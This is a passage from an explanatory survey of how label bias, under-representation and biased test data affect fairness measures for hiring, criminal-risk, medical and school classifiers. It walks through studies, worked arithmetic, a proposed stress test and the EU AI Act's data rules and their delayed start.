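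Omission looks better when judged by true positive rates than by EOD. The rates were higher without the group in seven of the eight cases, and on COMPAS the difference was large (0.72 against 0.55). But balanced accuracy improved in only one of the eight cases and fell in four. Omission mostly led the classifier to give more positive predictions to members of the group, unqualified as well as qualified.

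An employer could also correct the labels, or include the group and impose equal opportunity, which in Blum and Stangl's model undoes label bias of 20% under fairly weak conditions. Ceccon and colleagues tested neither option. Omitting the group would rule out equal opportunity, the constraint that the theory recommends, because measuring the group's true positive rate requires positive examples from it.

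Ceccon and colleagues seem right on the narrower point that adding more data with the same fault doesn't help, because it leaves the wrong standard in place. They warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and suggest using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing first and training second.

### When representation does matter

*Gender Shades* (2018) is a major source of the belief that missing people cause unfairness. In it, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The error rate was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Because they tested finished products, they couldn't vary the training data to isolate the cause. According to *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021), companies then collected more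 data on the groups their programs had failed, which reduced the errors and often raised overall accuracy too. This suggests that missing data contributed to the errors.

Rolf and colleagues then kept the total size of the training data fixed and varied each group's share from 0 to 100%. In one task, a neural network classified pictures by whether their subject moves by air or by land, and the groups were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). The overall error rate rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% of the training data or more than 80%. In a skin-lesion task, errors rose sharply when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%. The shares had much less effect on the overall results for three non-image datasets, including Adult grouped by sex.

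To describe this, they fitted a curve to each group's error:

error ≈ A·m^(−p) + B·n^(−q) + C

Here m is the number of training examples from the group, n is the number from everybody, and C is the error that no amount of data removes. The first term shrinks only with more data from the group, while the second shrinks with more data from anyone. For animals, the second term is practically zero. Cutting their examples from 10,000 to 2,000 while keeping the total fixed raises the predicted error from 2.6% to 5.4%. For women in Adult, the same cut adds about 0.2 percentage points. These figures treat the published coefficients as already squared, because squaring them would put women's predicted error below 1%. Rolf and colleagues caution against reading the coefficients too exactly, because quite different values fit the data about equally well.

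The two studies' results therefore agree on Adult, and their conclusions differ mostly over which datasets to generalise from. Training on pictures of planes does very little to help a model recognise birds, whereas education and job predict income in much the same way for men and women.

The curve also supports over-representing small groups. The first few hundred examples of a group reduce error the most, so if A and p are the same for both groups, overall error is lowest when the smaller group's share of the training data is larger than its share of the population. For an employer with r = 0.25 and p = 0.5, the best share is 32%. In practice, that share is hard to estimate. When Rolf and colleagues tried with a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, their ten estimates for the largest new dataset ranged from almost 0 to 82%.

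They also found that giving more weight to an under-represented group helped most when the group was nearly absent, but did little on Adult and made predictions worse on the book reviews. Small groups tended to suffer more when the data included a column for group membership, probably because the model had to learn group-specific rules from few people. Ceccon and colleagues left that column out, which may have made missing people look less harmful than they would be for a fairness method that uses it.

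Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They propose that a group's share of the data matters when, among cases with the same true label, its members differ from other people in the internal representation that the model uses for its final decision. For these cases, the distance between two groups, ε, is the largest difference in the share of each group that falls in any one region of that representation.

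One theorem applies to models that share a representation and differ only in the final layer. For these models, changing the groups' shares in the training data can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy, where ε is the distance between groups for each label. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one percentage point, the limit is five points. The theorem limits the change for groups that are close together, but it doesn't prove that distant groups are at risk.

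Experiments support the second half. In a test with coloured handwritten digits, a model had to tell even numbers from odd. It was harmed by training without the digits on one side of 5, but not by training without red digits. On real data, leaving a group out of training lowered accuracy for that group by anywhere from nothing, for older patients in chest X-rays, to almost 10%, for skin images from one source. When Alloula and colleagues adapted two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by the type of X-ray view or procedure raised average group accuracy by two or three percentage points. Most of these tests retrained only the final layer. Training the whole model made some effects up to ten times larger, so the small effects may not hold for models trained from scratch.

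This distance isn't the same as proxy strength, which helps to explain the results of Ceccon and colleagues. A model can identify sex almost perfectly from the NIH X-rays, yet removing 80% of the women raised the EOD by only 0.02, presumably because most diseases look much the same in both sexes. Wrong labels do damage whenever the model can recognise the group, while missing people do so when the group also needs a different rule, or when too few of its members remain for the model to learn the right one.

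### Wrong outlines in image models

Label bias can also affect segmentation models, which outline objects in pictures. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) used 30,000 photographs of faces, each with a mask marking the face. They shrank the masks for some of the women and left the men's unchanged. They measured accuracy as the area where the predicted and correct masks overlap, divided by the total area the two cover, so 100% is a perfect match.

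| Share of women's masks shrunk | Gap between men and women on the correct masks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 17.0 points |
| 100% | 21.0 points |

The gap tripled between 50% and 75%, about where we would expect a jump based on the arithmetic for simple classifiers. Pixels near the edge of a woman's face are part of the face, but once more than half of them are labeled "background", predicting "background" for such pixels is most accurate on the training data.

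Label bias also made the groups easier to tell apart. When all the women's masks were wrong, the average man and the average woman were 2.5 times as far apart in the model's internal representation as with correct masks. Proxy strength in a neural network therefore depends partly on training and can't be fully measured from the data beforehand, because information about the group helps the model predict biased labels.

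Fairness penalties didn't help on the faces. With half of the women's masks shrunk, penalties based on equalized odds, demographic parity or both left gaps of 5.6 to 5.8 points, against 5.5 without a penalty. There is little theoretical reason to expect better, because the wrong labels all lie along the edge of the face. The errors therefore depend on a pixel's features, which makes even the measured true positive rate unreliable. The penalties did better on skin lesions, where Parikh and colleagues gave darker-skinned patients more of the loosely drawn outlines. The gap fell from 19.6 points to between 13 and 14, though average accuracy also fell by about two points. This improvement is harder to interpret because those images have several human outlines and no single correct one.

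The paper's own method trains the model to learn separately how each group's masks were drawn, then predicts everyone's masks in the way the men's were drawn. This cut the gap on faces from 5.5 points to 0.5 when half of the women's masks were shrunk, and from 21.0 to 8.9 when all of them were. The method requires knowing which group has the better labels. When the program instead picked the group whose masks were easier to learn, it picked correctly, but the gaps were still 4.2 and 16.1 points.

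## What can be measured when the test data is biased too?

An employer usually gets its test data by setting aside part of the records it trains on, so the test labels have the same faults as the training labels. Most of the experiments so far scored classifiers on a clean test set, which avoids this problem. Without a clean test set, the measured error rate and false positive rate are wrong if some qualified people are labeled unqualified. The measured EOD can still be right, but only if those labeling errors are unrelated to people's features.

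### How a perfect classifier scores

Suppose the disadvantaged group in the test data has 1,000 members, 400 of them qualified, and a quarter of the qualified members are wrongly labeled "unqualified" (ν = 0.25). A perfect classifier accepts exactly the 400 qualified people. When scored against the test labels, 300 of those acceptances count as correct and 100 as mistakes.

| Measure | True value | Value on the test labels |
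|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0% | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 100/700 = 14.3% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 300/300 = 100% |
| Acceptance rate | 40% | 40% |

If the advantaged group's labels are correct, the perfect classifier's measured equal opportunity difference (EOD) is zero, as it should be. But its measured false positive rates differ by 14 points between the groups, so it appears to violate equalized odds.

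The employer can't correct the measured error rate by subtracting 10 points, because the distortion differs between classifiers. If a group has base rate b and a fraction ν of its qualified people are randomly mislabelled as unqualified, a classifier with true positive rate t has bν(2t − 1) added to its measured error rate. The test counts accepting a mislabelled person as an error and rejecting one as correct, so the added term grows with the share of qualified people the classifier accepts.

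Biased test labels can reverse a comparison between two classifiers. Suppose classifier A accepts 320 of the 400 qualified people and 60 of the 600 unqualified ones, while classifier B accepts 240 qualified people and no unqualified ones. A makes 140 mistakes and B makes 160. On the test labels, however, A appears to make 200 and B 180, so an employer that goes by the error rate picks B, the worse classifier. The measured true positive rates are still correct, at 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B.

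The measured error rate is also distorted when people are missing from the test data. If half of the qualified people are missing at random and all the labels are correct, A's measured error rate falls from 14% to 12.5%, because A misclassifies qualified people more often than unqualified people and they are now a smaller share of the test data.

### When the EOD goes wrong

The measured true positive rate covers only the qualified people whose labels are right. It exceeds the true rate by

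ν × (acceptance rate of correctly labelled qualified people − acceptance rate of mislabelled ones).

Mislabelling people with unconventional résumés can therefore hide a real gap, just as losing them from the data did in the earlier example. If the classifier accepts 255 of the 300 correctly labelled qualified people but only 45 of the 100 mislabelled ones, the measured rate is 0.85 and the true rate is 0.75. If the advantaged group's rate is also 0.85, the employer measures an EOD of zero when the true EOD is 0.10.

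The error will often make the classifier look fairer than it is, because a classifier trained on the same recruiters' labels tends to learn to reject the kinds of people they mislabelled. But the error can't be larger than ν. If ν is 0.08, a rough estimate for large American employers, even a difference of 0.4 between the two acceptance rates would shift the EOD by only about 0.03.

### Exam results and guesses about them

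The SchoolPerformance dataset can be used to test this with real human bias, because each of its 856 secondary school students has one label for whether they passed an exam and another based on a stranger's guess. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, treat the exam results as fair because every student had a chance to show what they could do, unlike job applicants who never get hired.

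The guesses came from people recruited online (Lenders, 2024, *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*). Each person saw profiles of eight students, ranked the students and predicted their grades. Each profile gave a male or female name and a few facts such as study time. Some participants first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school, such as examples of two boys with low grades and a girl with a high one.

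To turn the rankings into labels, Lenders marked the two lowest-ranked students in each set of eight as failing and the two highest-ranked as passing. The other four apparently kept their exam results, so the "biased" labels mix guesses with true results. Of the students who passed the exam, 105 of the 346 boys (ν = 0.30) and 54 of the 361 girls (ν = 0.15) are wrongly marked as failing. Of those who failed, 7 of the 82 boys and 17 of the 67 girls are wrongly marked as passing. Real bias was therefore more complex than in Blum and Stangl's model, with errors in both groups and in both directions.

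These counts are enough to work out how three simple classifiers would score on each set of labels:

| Classifier | Error rate on biased labels | Error rate on exam results | EOD on biased labels | EOD on exam results | Gap in pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts every exam result correctly | 21.4% | 0% | 0.02 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Copies the biased labels | 0% | 21.4% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Passes everyone | 33.2% | 17.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

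The copying classifier is less accurate than passing everyone, and it fails deserving boys twice as often as deserving girls, yet it looks perfectly accurate and perfectly fair on the biased labels. The gap in pass rates is the only measure in the table that someone with only those labels could use to detect a problem. The gap is the same for both sets of labels because it is calculated without them.

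The EOD fails here because the wrong labels depend on the students' features. Students who study less than two hours a week make up about a third of the data, but they received 94 of the 159 wrong fails. A classifier can easily learn to fail such students. About two thirds of them are boys, so the stereotype about study time harms boys more even though it doesn't refer to sex. Similarly, among students who drink heavily, 37% of the girls and 34% of the boys received wrong fails, but far more boys drink heavily.

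### Ten methods scored on both sets of labels

In *ABCFair*, MaryBeth Defrance, Maarten Buyl and Tijl De Bie trained ten fairness methods on the biased labels and scored them on both sets. Four were pre-processing methods:

- Data Repairer and Learning Fair Representations, which try to remove the link between group and features
- Prevalence Sampling, which changes how often groups appear
- Label Flipping, which changes labels

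Five were in-processing methods: exponentiated gradient, prejudice remover, two other fairness penalties, and LAFTR (a form of adversarial debiasing). The tenth, Error Parity, sets a separate cut-off for each group after training.

All the methods used a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The researchers ran each at five or more strengths and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. They grouped students by sex and parents' education.

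Fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured on the biased labels, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate when measured on the exam results. The methods with the better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the exam results, so choosing a method by its performance on the biased labels, as is usual, would have tended to favor the worse ones.

Part of the gain in accuracy may arise because the biased labels are too harsh on everyone. They show 67% of students passing, but 83% passed the exam. Of the 180 boys labelled "fail", 105 had passed. A method that switched some of these boys to "pass" at random would be right 58% of the time, so it would improve both fairness and accuracy without identifying which boys had passed. Narrowing the gap by failing more girls would usually reduce accuracy.

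That might explain why Lenders got a less encouraging result from the same data. She tested four methods, including exponentiated gradient with a demographic parity constraint and massaging, which relabels borderline boys as passes and borderline girls as fails. Both looked effective on the biased labels. On the exam results, both narrowed the gap in pass rates but were less accurate than training without a fairness method. The girls' labels were already too low, and massaging lowers them further. Exponentiated gradient's results also varied with the underlying classifier.

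In both experiments, biased labels were a poor guide to which method was best, but the results differ on whether fairness improves accuracy. The dataset is too small to determine which result is correct. If a fifth of the students are in the test set, the boys' true positive rate is based on about 70 people and has a standard error of about 0.05.

The exam results also have limits as a standard of truth. Lenders and Calders argued that the results are fair with respect to sex, and the pass rates of 84% for girls and 81% for boys are consistent with that. The argument is weaker for parents' education, the other grouping in *ABCFair*, because educated parents may be better able to pay for private lessons. In that case, the results may still correctly record who passed, but equal pass rates would be a less obvious goal.

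### The same problem with injected bias

Results on larger datasets are similar. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, injected bias into school and online-course records and scored every classifier on both the biased and the original test data. To create label bias, they subtracted a penalty from each disadvantaged student's score and added random noise before applying the pass mark. The wrong labels therefore fell mostly on students who had barely passed, which is more realistic than choosing them at random.

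One dataset covers 7,040 students on an online science and technology course, with men as the disadvantaged group. The two best methods on the original labels were versions of reject option, one aimed at equal acceptance rates and the other at equal true positive rates. Both looked bad on accuracy and fairness when judged on the biased labels. Massaging, deleting the group column, and equalized odds post-processing looked good on the biased labels but had lost a lot of accuracy on the original ones.

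Legast and colleagues conclude that scores on biased labels don't contain enough information to infer the real scores. Reversing the ranking and choosing the method that looks worst on biased labels doesn't solve this, because a useless classifier also looks bad on them.

Their results on acceptance rates support the arithmetic above. Label bias left the measured statistical parity difference unchanged for every classifier, but leaving people out of the data distorted it. In one scenario, they removed disadvantaged students who had passed and advantaged students who had failed. Massaging and the version of reject option aimed at equal acceptance rates then reduced the measured gap by discriminating against the advantaged group.

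Removing people from the data also changed the measured equalized odds gap, though less. When removal depends only on group and label, the gap should in theory stay the same on average, so the change in that scenario was probably sampling noise. Legast and colleagues also tested a scenario in which disadvantaged students with low scores were more likely to be missing, where the gap could really change.

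### How little label error can overturn a finding

When nobody knows which labels are wrong, an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to ask how many wrong labels it would take to reverse a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues applied it to calibration, which for a risk score means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups.

COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10, passes a standard statistical test of calibration when the label is arrest. It would fail if 20 white reoffenders with a score of 8 had escaped arrest. This is a worst case, because Fogliato and colleagues chose the score at which hidden reoffenders would most affect the result. When they limited the hidden reoffenders at each score to a tenth of the number arrested, the minimum needed for failure rose to 30. Under a different test, COMPAS could fail if hidden reoffenders made up 4% of white defendants,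 and it would fail at 7% whatever their scores.

Label error can also make a fair score look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The evidence was overwhelming on the recorded labels, but it could disappear if 1,001 white reoffenders, 6.9% of all white reoffenders in the data, had gone undetected.

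Some findings are more robust to biased test data. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, wrongly rated white defendants as high risk less often than Black defendants, and wrongly rated them as low risk more often. Among white defendants, 23% of those with no new arrest had a high-risk score, and 48% of those arrested again had a low-risk score. If some white defendants reoffended without being arrested, could both racial gaps be smaller than they appear?

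Fogliato and colleagues' conditions show that white reoffenders who escaped arrest could not shrink both gaps if the labels for Black defendants are correct. The first gap shrinks only if fewer than 23% of these hidden reoffenders have high-risk scores, and the second only if fewer than 48% have low-risk scores. Every hidden reoffender has one or the other, so the two shares must add up to 100% and the conditions cannot both hold. At least one gap is therefore at least as large as it looks, however many hidden reoffenders there are.

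*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) automates this kind of analysis for several types of bias, and its computed bounds match the ones that Fogliato and colleagues derived by hand. It also warns that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security. For example, an employer that assumes ν is at most 0.02 will find that label errors can't move its EOD by more than 0.02. How far the employer can trust that limit depends on its evidence that ν is that small.

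### Choosing comparable people for the test

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose changing who is in the test set. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* uses propensity score matching, a technique from medical and social research. A propensity score is normally the probability that someone with given characteristics receives a treatment. Comparing treated and untreated people with similar scores imitates a randomised trial. The paper pairs members of the two demographic groups in a similar way and measures fairness on the pairs.

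The choice of test data had a large effect on measured fairness. On Adult, with groups defined by sex, only 19% of the test set had a match. The EOD was 0.23 on the full test set and 0.03 on the matched subset, and the statistical parity difference fell from 0.19 to zero. Across eight combinations of dataset and group, matching reduced the EOD by 58% on average but changed accuracy by only about 1%. In one of the eight, a medical survey, matching increased the EOD by half.

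The parity difference fell to zero in all eight, which is suspicious. According to the published algorithm, the propensity model learns from the outcome labels, so its score predicts who gets the good outcome, not who belongs to which group. If a woman and a man have nearly the same predicted chance of a high income, a classifier trained on the same data will usually give them the same answer. Equal acceptance rates among the pairs are therefore mostly a result of how the researchers chose the pairs, and are weak evidence of whether the classifier is fair.

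Peng and colleagues suggest that people without a match are more likely to be victims of discrimination. They propose reporting how unfairness changes as the share of unmatched people in the test set grows, which is more informative than a single number. But people can also lack a match because the groups really differ. The method also needs reasonably large batches of test data and a model whose scores are fine-grained enough to tell people apart.

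More fundamentally, matching doesn't correct any labels. Suppose ν is 0.25 in the disadvantaged group and the scoring model can infer group membership. A disadvantaged applicant with an 80% chance of being qualified gets a score of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The matching procedure pairs this person with an advantaged applicant whose true chance is 60%. A classifier that treats the two alike passes the test, although the disadvantaged applicant is more likely to be qualified.

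## How should a fair classifier be tested before deployment?

An employer can test a fair classifier by injecting bias into its own training data. This is easy to compute, but deciding how much bias to inject is harder because the employer can't tell from its records how biased they already are.

### A stress test in steps

Sharma and colleagues suggest that their experiment could become a test suite for checking fair classifiers before deployment. A version for one employer, with a few changes, might look like this:

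1. Name the suspected fault. For each group, work out who could have gone missing before reaching the records, and who decided the labels.
2. Choose plausible ranges, for instance β_pos of 1, 0.7 and 0.5, β_neg of 1 and 0.7, and ν of 0, 0.1 and 0.2.
3. Set aside a test set before changing anything, and give it the most reliable labels available. Keep the mix of groups and labels the same in both parts of the data.
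4. Inject each fault separately, then together. The ranges above give 18 combinations, including one with no injected bias.
5. Retrain every method ten times per combination, removing and relabelling different people each time.
6. Plot error rate against EOD for every run, next to a plain classifier trained on the same damaged data.

Testing a plain classifier and two fair methods this way takes 540 training runs, about 1% of the number in the audit by Sharma and colleagues. Exponentiated gradient and adaptive reweighing are natural choices for the two fair methods because they were among the stable methods in that audit.

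Runs that combine under-representation and label bias matter because the two together raise the threshold the disadvantaged group must meet more than either does alone. Keeping the sign of the EOD also helps distinguish errors against the group from errors in its favour.

At least one test should use label errors that are not random, for example by mislabelling only qualified people with unconventional résumés, because a method that passes every test with random errors could still fail this one.

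### A better average or a smaller spread?

The results may not show a single best classifier. The invented numbers below illustrate the decision for the employer with 4,000 applicants. Each cell gives the error rate and EOD on the test set, averaged over ten runs.

| Injected bias | Plain classifier | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0%, 0.20 | 16.4%, 0.01 | 17.2%, 0.06 |
| β_pos = 0.5 | 16.9%, 0.32 | 16.6%, 0.02 | 17.3%, 0.06 |
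| ν = 0.2 | 16.7%, 0.29 | 16.6%, 0.03 | 17.3%, 0.06 |
| Both | 17.8%, 0.44 | 17.4%, 0.14 | 17.4%, 0.07 |
| Average | 16.9%, 0.31 | 16.8%, 0.05 | 17.3%, 0.06 |

Method A has better averages than method B, but its EOD rises to 0.14 when both faults are present. Of the 400 qualified disadvantaged applicants, 56 fewer would then get an interview than if they were selected at the other group's rate. With method B, the shortfall would be 28.

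The averages weight the four rows equally, but the employer has no reason to believe they are equally likely. If the chance of both faults is p, and the other three rows are equally likely, the expected EOD is 0.02 + 0.12p for A and 0.06 + 0.01p for B. B is fairer on average when p is above about 36%. Good evidence that the labels are accurate would therefore favour A, and evidence of both faults would favour B.

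An employer that can't rule out the combination should probably choose B. B is at most 0.8 percentage points less accurate than A, and A's failure might be hard to notice later because the employer's routine test data could have the same faults as its training data. If the employer has set a firm limit on the EOD, such as 0.10, only B stays within it in every row.

### Why the records can't supply the ranges

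Suppose 20% of the disadvantaged group's members in the data are labeled "qualified", compared with 40% of the advantaged group's. At least four histories could have produced these rates. Each history in the table starts with 1,000 people, and the last column gives the threshold that a classifier without fairness constraints would set for the disadvantaged group if it can identify the group's members.

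| True share qualified | Bias | People in the data | Labelled qualified | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 0.50 |
| 40% | ν = 0.5 | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 1.00 |
| 40% | β_pos = 0.375 | 750 | 150 (20%) | 0.73 |
| 40% | β_pos = 0.6 and ν = 0.3 | 840 | 168 (20%) | 0.81 |

In the first history the plain classifier is right and needs no correction. In the second it rejects the whole group.

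More data or better features won't show whether the records are biased or accurate. With ν = 0.5, people with an 80% chance of being qualified get a positive label 40% of the time. A company with perfect labels would have identical records if its applicants with the same features really had a 40% chance. Under-representation creates the same problem. With β_pos = 0.375, an 80% chance appears in the data as 60%, which can't be distinguished from a true 60%. Ceccon and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate records of a real group difference.

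The records can sometimes set an upper limit on ν, as in the example from Favier and colleagues. If 70% of disadvantaged applicants with a certain degree are labelled qualified, and ν is the same for the whole group, then ν is at most 0.3, which rules out the second history. But the records can never rule out ν = 0, and they set no comparable limit on β_pos.

### Evidence from outside

A second set of labels gives the most direct evidence about ν. In the second history, 200 of the 800 people labelled "unqualified" are actually qualified. If new reviewers re-examined a random 200 of the 800 and made no mistakes, they would find about 50 qualified people. Allowing for sampling error, the employer could estimate ν to be between roughly 0.44 and 0.55 and stress-test the classifier over that range. In the first and third histories, the reviewers would find no qualified people.

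Real reviewers make mistakes, and even a low error rate can distort the estimate of ν. If the labels were right but the reviewers wrongly passed 5% of unqualified people, they would "find" 40 hidden positives among the 800, and the employer would estimate ν at 0.17. Re-examining people from the advantaged group too would show how lenient the reviewers are. Reviewers should not see names or the original decisions, or they may repeat the original bias.

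Ceccon and colleagues recommend finding several possible target labels and using both statistics and knowledge of the field to choose among them. For an employer, these might be skills test scores, supervisors' ratings and how long people stay. Agreement between two labels is reassuring only if they come from different sources. A supervisor's rating and the same supervisor's promotion decision, for example, largely reflect the same judgment.

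Another option is an audit with fictitious applications, like the one by Kline and colleagues that gave the rough estimate of ν = 0.08. This tests recruiters directly, but a single employer would need to send itself about 13,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting that study's average gap of 2.1 percentage points. A smaller audit could still detect severe discrimination.

Counts of people help estimate β_pos and β_neg. An application log would show that 250 people went missing in the third history, but not whether they were qualified. It would also omit people who never applied, so the employer needs population figures for them, such as the group's share of people with the relevant licence. If that share is 25% but the group makes up only 14% of those labelled qualified in the records, as in the first two histories, the records may be faulty. The comparison doesn't show which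 fault is responsible, and the group's share may be different among licence holders who would want this job.

### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues propose a way to describe a dataset's biases without any clean data. Their Data Bias Profile has three measures:

- Representation difference (RD) is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. For the employer it is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.
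- Separation difference (SD) is meant to detect label bias. It compares how well a trained classifier's scores separate positives from negatives in each group.
- Sensitive AUC (sAUC) is the proxy strength from their earlier experiments.

SD is the average of two gaps. The first is the AUC within the advantaged group minus the AUC within the disadvantaged group. The second is the probability that an advantaged positive scores above a disadvantaged negative, minus the probability that a disadvantaged positive scores above an advantaged negative. If the first gap is 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06 and the second is 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12, SD is 0.09. Label bias should raise both gaps. It puts qualified people among the disadvantaged group's recorded negatives, which makes the two labels harder to separate, and it leads the classifier to score the whole group lower.

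Ceccon and colleagues tested the measures by introducing one fault at a time. They removed members of the disadvantaged group, mislabelled its positives, or added a feature that revealed group membership (a proxy). On nearly every dataset, each measure rose with its own fault and stayed roughly level under the other two. On COMPAS, however, SD barely responded to wrong labels, which is worrying because those labels badly damaged the classifier's accuracy for both groups. A low SD is therefore weak evidence that the labels are sound, at least when proxies are weak.

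RD has a different weakness, in that it doesn't depend on which members of the group are missing. If half of the employer's 400 qualified disadvantaged applicants are missing, RD rises from 0.5 to 0.58. It rises by the same amount if 200 people are missing at random from the whole group, which does far less harm. SD doesn't help, because random removals within a label leave a given classifier's AUCs unchanged on average. The profile therefore has no measure for the more damaging kind of under-representation. A high RD also may not indicate harm. It is 0.78 on Folktables, where removing the group entirely didn't change the EOD.

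The profile can still help an employer decide what to try first. On Adult, with groups defined by marital status, the profile showed strong proxies and signs of label bias, and removing the single feature most correlated with marital status made the classifier much fairer. On Folktables, both signals were weak, and the same step had almost no effect.

Ceccon and colleagues call the profile a proof of concept and list several limits. The profile covers three kinds of bias and leaves out others, such as features that are less accurate for one group. It handles only two groups at a time. It has no thresholds for what counts as too much bias, so it is useful for comparing datasets but can't determine whether one is acceptable. An SD of 0.09 can't be converted into a value of ν, so the employer still needs outside evidence for the stress test.

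### Does matching the method to the fault work?

Once an employer has identified a likely fault, it could pick a method designed for that fault. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) presents a toolkit of 12 fairness methods, each listed with the bias it mainly addresses. Reweighing is for a link between group and label, massaging is for label bias, and SMOTE is for under-representation. SMOTE creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones.

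The first tests used synthetic medical datasets, each with a fault that suited a particular method. On average, single methods reduced the equalized odds gap by 0.018 and accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, while combinations of methods reduced the gap by 0.033 and accuracy by 2.1 points. These gains are small for tests designed around the methods, and some combinations widened the gap.

The toolkit did much worse on real records, where the task was to predict strokes within two years among 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Souligne and colleagues measured gaps across combinations of race and sex.

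| | Single methods | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reduced the equalized odds gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Average change in the gap | +0.072 | +0.163 |
| Average change in accuracy | −1.5 points | −2.6 points |

Roughly three quarters of the attempts failed to narrow the gap, and on average they widened it. One combination, a random forest with reweighing and group-balanced sampling, cut the gap from 0.063 to 0.014 with almost no change in accuracy.

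The stroke task doesn't isolate the effects of under-representation or label bias, because the training patients came from different states and earlier years than the test patients. Black patients made up 9% of the training data and 28% of the test data, and the stroke rate rose from 7% to 15%. If Black patients had strokes at the same rate as everyone else, the test set contains only about 100 strokes among them, so the gaps for Black men and Black women are noisy. The combination that scores best among many on one test set also probably does so partly by chance. An employer that searches for a method this way should check the chosen one on data it hasn't used yet.

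The results are a good reason to include a plain classifier in every stress test. They also suggest testing whether a method works on the data fault it is meant to correct. Massaging, for example, is FairSelect's remedy for label bias, but it reduced accuracy when Lenders scored it on students' actual exam results.

Software for applying fairness methods is easy to get but seems harder to use well. The AI Fairness 360 toolkit that Sharma and colleagues used is readily available, and they published their code for injecting bias. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, studied 204 software projects that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries, along with 4,212 issues and comments from the libraries' discussion pages. Users often asked which method to choose and generally lacked the expertise to check the results after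 applying one.

### When the mix of applicants changes

A classifier can also become unfair because the people it is used on after deployment differ from those in its training data. *Fairness Transferability* (2022) gives an example with American census data, in which changes in states' populations and incomes between 2014 and 2018 could make a classifier trained on 2014 data less fair and less accurate.

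Shifty, a family of algorithms from *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere and colleagues, 2022), handles one version of this problem. The user states how far the shares of certain groups might move, and Shifty aims to guarantee fairness, with high confidence, for any mix within those bounds. It needs no data from the place of deployment. It works roughly as follows:

1. Split the training data in two, and use one part to find a candidate classifier.
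2. On the other part, calculate an upper confidence limit on the candidate's unfairness for the worst mix of people within the bounds.
3. Return the classifier if that limit is acceptable. Otherwise, return nothing.

For example, suppose a classifier's EOD is 0.02 among recent graduates and 0.12 among experienced applicants, and that experienced applicants make up the same share of qualified applicants in both groups. At today's share of 20%, the overall EOD is 0.04. At 50%, it is 0.07. An employer with an EOD limit of 0.05 would approve this classifier based on today's applicants, but Shifty would reject it if the stated range for that share went up to 50%.

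Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on Adult and on a dataset of university entrance exams and students' later success. They report that its classifiers stayed fair under such shifts, while existing methods didn't. In *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Buchner, Schutte and colleagues reran the experiments with the original code. Their results supported the fairness guarantee, but they couldn't confirm the claim that Shifty loses no accuracy when it has enough data.

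The guarantee assumes that only the groups' shares change, and that people within each group stay the same. Uniform under-representation fits this assumption, but wrong labels don't, because they change the data about people within a group. Shifty would calculate its confidence limit from those labels and could approve an unfair classifier, so it is a useful addition to the stress test but can't replace the runs with ν above zero.

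### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act classes software for recruiting and selecting job applicants as high-risk, and Article 10 sets rules for the data behind such systems. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires the system's provider to:

- examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations"
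- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases
- state its assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure and represent
- identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and how to address them
- use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors

These rules cover test data as well as training data, so a provider can't satisfy them by cleaning only the training data. The phrase about outputs and future inputs describes an employer that retrains on its own past decisions. But Article 10 doesn't specify a fairness measure, a limit or a method. Ceccon and colleagues complain that such rules leave the practical work undefined. A stress test would be a reasonable way to document the examination and the choice of a remedy, though Article 10 doesn't establish that it would be enough.

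The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the delay as the most consequential of the amendments. A hiring tool already in use before December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

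The same regulation makes one part of the stress test easier. Calculating an EOD requires knowing who belongs to which group, and EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use this data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It extends the permission to organisations that use those systems and to other AI systems. The legislators wanted the article to apply early so that providers could prepare for Article 10.

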